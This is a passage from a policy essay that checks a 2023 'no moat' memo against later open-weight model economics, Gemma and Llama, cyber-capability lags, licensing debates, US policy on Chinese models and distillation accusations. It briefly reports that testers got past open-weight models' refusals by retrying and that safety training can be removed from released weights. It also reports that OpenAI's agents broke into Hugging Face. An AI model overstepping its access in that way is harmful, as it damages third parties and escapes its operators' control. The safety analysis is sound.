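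Open-weight models can still hurt closed developers without taking their customers. If an open-weight model can do a job for $1, a closed one is worth at most $1 plus whatever the buyer gains from its better work. Patience argues that open-weight models therefore limit prices even where few people use them. The limit is probably tight for routine work. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, cites two studies that found open-weight models 70–90% cheaper than equally capable closed ones. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Closed developers can charge a larger premium for harder work. Anthropic charged more than three times as much per token for Fable 5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K3.

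The best open-weight models are no longer especially cheap or unrestricted. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek more than doubled the price of its output in August. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) pointed out that Kimi K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to the model to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Sernau had assumed that paid models would compete with "free, unrestricted" alternatives. That described a leaked copy of LLaMA fairly well, but the companies that now fund the development of the strongest open-weight models want to recover some of what they spend.

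In an early reply to the memo, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the costs of computing power, data and skilled staff would leave a few companies in control of the most advanced models, with intense competition just behind them. They did not greatly underestimate either the concentration or the competition, and their forecast has held up better than Sernau's.

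### Gemma and the advice to Google

Sernau's advice was more moderate than his forecast. He wanted Google to help outside products work with its models, publish the weights of small models, accept some loss of control, and lead the developers who built on its work, as it had with Android and Chrome.

Google has since done much of this. In February 2024 it released Gemma, a family of small open-weight models based on the same research as Gemini, its closed flagship. The terms for the first three versions let Google restrict how people used them. As Lambert noted in the Harvard lecture, Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model. In June, Lacombe and Martins (2026) presented a version for laptops in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. Gemma 4 was still the current generation in late November, according to Google DeepMind's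 official documentation, *Google Gemma Open Models*.

In August, Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that Gemma had passed one billion downloads. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems download the same files repeatedly, but Interconnects' description of Gemma 4 as "a wild success" also suggests that the models are popular.

There is no evidence that the memo led to any of this. Hassabis said in 2023 that he disagreed with its conclusions, and OpenAI and Nvidia later released open-weight models of their own, so competition is enough to explain it. Publishing small models still looks like good advice, because it let Google reach developers who would never have paid for Gemini while keeping its most valuable models closed.

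Google has also followed the advice on outside integrations further than Sernau might have expected. In October 2026 it launched a Gemini agent that chooses a model for each task, including Anthropic's Claude. Patience thinks this lets Google compete for customers without first having the best model. This approach is a plausible answer to Sernau's question about where Google adds value.

The comparison with Android and Chrome is less convincing. Google gives Android away, but phone makers who want its app store have to accept its terms, and Chrome sends people to Google's search engine by default. A downloaded copy of Gemma, however, runs on anyone's hardware without contacting Google, and under Apache 2.0 Google cannot control how people use it. Sernau wanted Google to give up control of its models and also own the ecosystem around them, but the more control it gives up, the harder that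 ecosystem is to own. Google does not lead the ecosystem either. Lambert observed that by early 2026 researchers were using Alibaba's Qwen models as their default.

### What Meta gained

Sernau called Meta the "one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its model for free. Meta acted as if it agreed, releasing Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed commercial use. By 2024 it had counted nearly 350 million downloads of Llama models. A year after Llama 2, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best closed model.

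The lead did not last. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and Chinese companies took over as the main suppliers of strong open-weight models. Meta reorganised its AI work at great expense and in April 2026 released Muse Spark without publishing its weights. In October it released another closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark.

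In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged Muse Spark Open the strongest American open-weight model by a wide margin, though behind Kimi K3. Its restrictive licence requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate agreement before deploying the model. Products must display "Built with Muse", and the conditions extend to anything the model writes. Meta kept the American lead for only a few weeks. Thinking Machines passed it in November with Inkling 2 Small, and Amazon's Ergo took first place on 1 December (Lambert, 2026, *Podcast #21*).

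Meta certainly gained influence. For about two years, much of the world's academic research on language models used Llama, and Meta could apply the results. It is much less clear that Meta gained a lasting advantage. Developers who had built on Llama could switch to Qwen by downloading a different file and repeating some inexpensive training, and many did. If Llama's ecosystem had been a moat, Meta would have had more time to recover from one bad release.

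Vipra and Korinek agreed with the memo on one point, that a company might dominate a market by "owning their ecosystem" even if it could not keep its methods secret. In the mechanism they describe, a company gives away its model to attract developers, then charges them for a related product, such as the computers that run it. Meta has no cloud business, and Patience notes that it earns nothing directly from either Muse Wonder or Muse Spark Open. Its return has to come through advertising and its own apps, where outsiders cannot easily see it. Google, like Amazon, rents out computers, so the strategy Sernau admired in Meta is a better fit for his own employer.

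## What does the memo imply for AI safety and regulation?

Sernau wrote very little about safety. He listed "Responsible Release" among the problems that outsiders had dealt with before Google, but called it "obviated" rather than solved. Whole websites already offered art models with no restrictions, he wrote, and text models were not far behind. Later in the published text, he said that Google and OpenAI were trying to tightly control how people used their models, but that "this control is a fiction" because anyone with a forbidden purpose could pick a free model instead. He proposed no regulation and did not discuss catastrophic risk. He raised misuse only to argue that Google would lose little by giving up some control.

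### Do restrictions on closed models prevent misuse?

Spelled out, the argument behind these remarks runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release.
2. Users can remove a free model's safeguards, or choose a model that never had any.
3. Free models are about as capable as restricted ones.
4. Restrictions on closed models therefore prevent little misuse.

Few people dispute the first two premises. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explained why in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). A developer that keeps its model closed can monitor use, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it permanently loses all of these options. It can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often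 undo that training. AISI's testers met little resistance from open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but a few more attempts got past the refusal.

The weak step is the claim that free models are about as capable. A mediocre model is good enough for spam or crude propaganda, so Sernau was probably right about those even in 2023. But some harmful tasks need the best model available, and restricting access to that model gives defenders more time. Suppose a new closed model can find software flaws that no free model can, that free models catch up after six months, and that a hospital needs eight months to repair its systems. The hospital is exposed for two months if the developer keeps attackers away from the closed model, but for eight if the developer publishes the weights on the first day.

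AISI therefore treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Its testers found that GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them. Those networks also had no active defenders. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months, based on the newer GLM-5.3. That is longer than Epoch AI's estimate for general capability. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), British and American government testers also found in July that Kimi K3 was well below the leading models at cyberattack, although it was close to them on general benchmarks.

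So the control that Sernau called a fiction gave defenders about half a year in cybersecurity in 2026. That time helps only if they use it, and the lead may not last. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April.

Restrictions can also do some good where a free substitute exists. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works at Google DeepMind, compares them to locking a pistol in a cabinet instead of leaving it on the table. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), he points out that a closed model also has an owner whom victims can hold responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, in July 2026, Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI. Sernau's argument concerns only prevention, so it leaves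 out this benefit.

### Attacks in 2026

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributed the rise to attackers taking automated tools that security professionals had built to test defences. The attackers ran these tools on "cheap, capable open models" or on commercial models, using access bought from illegal resellers.

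This supports Sernau in part. Criminals are using free models, as he said they would. The resellers suggest that control over closed models is also imperfect, which he did not argue. But the NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency did not say how many of the attacks involved open-weight models, so its warning does not show how many would have happened without them.

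The low cost is credible. In AISI's network tests, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far. An attacker who can pay for dozens of attempts may not need the best model.

Cheap attacks also give defenders less time to act once they know about a flaw. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study that code to find the flaw. Epoch AI's researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A six-month lag between models does not protect users who are attacked before their update arrives.

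### Opposite policies from the same facts

People who agree that nobody can recall released weights draw opposite conclusions about what developers should do. Sernau thought control had already failed and Google should accept an "inevitable" compromise and publish small models. Others conclude that developers should be much more careful before release, because that is the last chance to withhold the model.

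The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes one person from each side of the debate over openness. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, favours openness because the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". A hospital can't adapt within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

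Papadatos has the stronger argument on cybersecurity for now. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Delangue's example is real, but Hugging Face is an AI company with unusually capable staff.

The risk may be greater in biology. In a July post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a sufficiently capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with weaker ones exempt. He did not want a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought the tests would have to be global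 to work, and that China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

Much of the disagreement goes away if each release is judged by what it adds to the models already available. When better models are already free, publishing another small one gives attackers almost nothing, and the case for releasing it is strong. But if a model can do something dangerous that no free model can, publishing it leaves defenders no more time to prepare. Sernau recommended releasing only small models, so his advice is easier to defend than his general claim that control is a fiction.

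### The 2023 dispute over licensing

On 16 May 2023, twelve days after the memo leaked, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. He proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Critics suspected that OpenAI was seeking protection from competitors. Sernau took no part in this dispute and had not mentioned licensing in the memo, but if he was right that OpenAI had no technical moat, the company would have benefited from a licensing rule that held back its competitors.

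Delangue compared requiring a licence to train models to requiring one to write code, and said it would concentrate power in a few hands. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman and also wanted an agency, warned the senators that rules could become so burdensome that only large companies could comply. That July, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, made the longest case against licensing in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that if AI does become extremely powerful, giving a few companies sole access to it is itself a grave danger, and that governments should regulate how people use models instead of who may build them.

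The safety case appeared the same month in *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They gave three reasons why ordinary rules might come too late. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and the abilities spread quickly through open release, theft or imitation. They wanted safety standards and reporting duties for the most capable models, and suggested that governments might enforce the standards through licences. Co-author Anton Korinek was also warning about concentration in the AI market that year.

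Altman said he did not want to hold back small companies or open-source work, and OpenAI repeated later that month that projects below a high threshold should need no licence. Such a rule would have exempted Vicuna and Koala. The critics still had a point, because such projects needed a strong base model, and whoever trained the next one might have needed a licence. Supporters of licensing wanted to stop the release of a dangerous base model. The same rule would therefore have protected both the public and the incumbents, and where the agency set the threshold would have determined how much it protected each. Congress did not adopt the proposal.

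### Washington and Chinese open-weight models

The dispute came back in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans that American officials had considered in 2025 for restricting Chinese models. One would have put Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American access without a licence. Another would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and pay for any breach. Officials who feared the plans would harm innovation stopped all of them.

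After Kimi K3 came out, senior officials discussed sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. They backed off when much of Silicon Valley objected, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

The main public objection was Microsoft's open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that such models let a hospital or a start-up use advanced AI without paying top prices or depending on one supplier, and that they create competition in models, chips and cloud services. They admitted that a developer cannot control weights after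 release and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they said that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that open weights let many more people look for faults.

The competition argument is strong, given how far open-weight models have pushed down prices for routine work. The research argument is good too. Artzi calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", and AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to the weights. Both arguments apply to nearly all models, but they are weaker for the few that might be dangerous, which researchers could study under controlled access. The claim that openness favours defenders is the weakest, and Amodei gave it as a reason for disagreeing with the letter.

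Every side had clear commercial interests. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. OpenAI still signed the letter, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive led the campaign for the letter. Artzi notes that Nvidia, which sells chips, gains when many companies train models and none is big enough to design its own chips.

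Amodei also objected, on practical grounds, to banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The same objection applies to the milder proposal in Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, which would let models onto the market only after they passed safety tests. That would give Moonshot a reason to take part, but it would not stop a criminal from downloading a model that failed.

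The administration did not require tests either. Its voluntary framework for testing advanced models, announced that summer, leaves out open-weight models, and The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* reports that this includes Chinese ones. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have compelled Moonshot to cooperate, but the exemption is still odd from a safety point of view. Testing matters most for open-weight models because nobody can withdraw them after release, while a developer can still repair a closed model.

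By mid-October the government had imposed no general ban and had not put the Chinese developers on the blacklist over distillation. Congress was considering narrower measures. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes a House bill that would keep Chinese models, and any software built on them, out of federal agencies. A section of the Senate's defence bill would apply to the Defense Department and also cover models derived from Chinese ones by fine-tuning or distillation. The rule on derived models would be hard to enforce if modified copies are as difficult to trace as the July signatories say.

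### The distillation accusations

Sernau approved of how Vicuna's developers got round OpenAI's restrictions on ChatGPT data. By 2026 American companies were describing much larger distillation efforts as theft. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, The Next Web reported. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused groups, mainly Chinese ones, of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns in a memorandum. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, but defended ordinary distillation as a legitimate way to make small models.

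Fake accounts are evidence that somebody was collecting Claude's answers, but they do not show how much of Kimi K3's ability came from them. Artzi reports that some researchers doubt the accusations because of the timeline and the limits of the technique. Kratsios himself wrote in the April memorandum, which Asia Times quotes, that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

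Distillation matters for safety because it helps keep the capability gap short. If closed developers can prevent it, they can give defenders more time. According to Zhou, Anthropic said in October that new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent, though they also lost the company some revenue and disrupted legitimate customers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that such safeguards helped delay Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5.

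Since 19 November the American government has also required licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Sernau assumed Google could only adapt to the closing gap. These measures are an attempt to widen it again, but they are too recent to judge. The accounts of delay come from unnamed insiders, and Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week.
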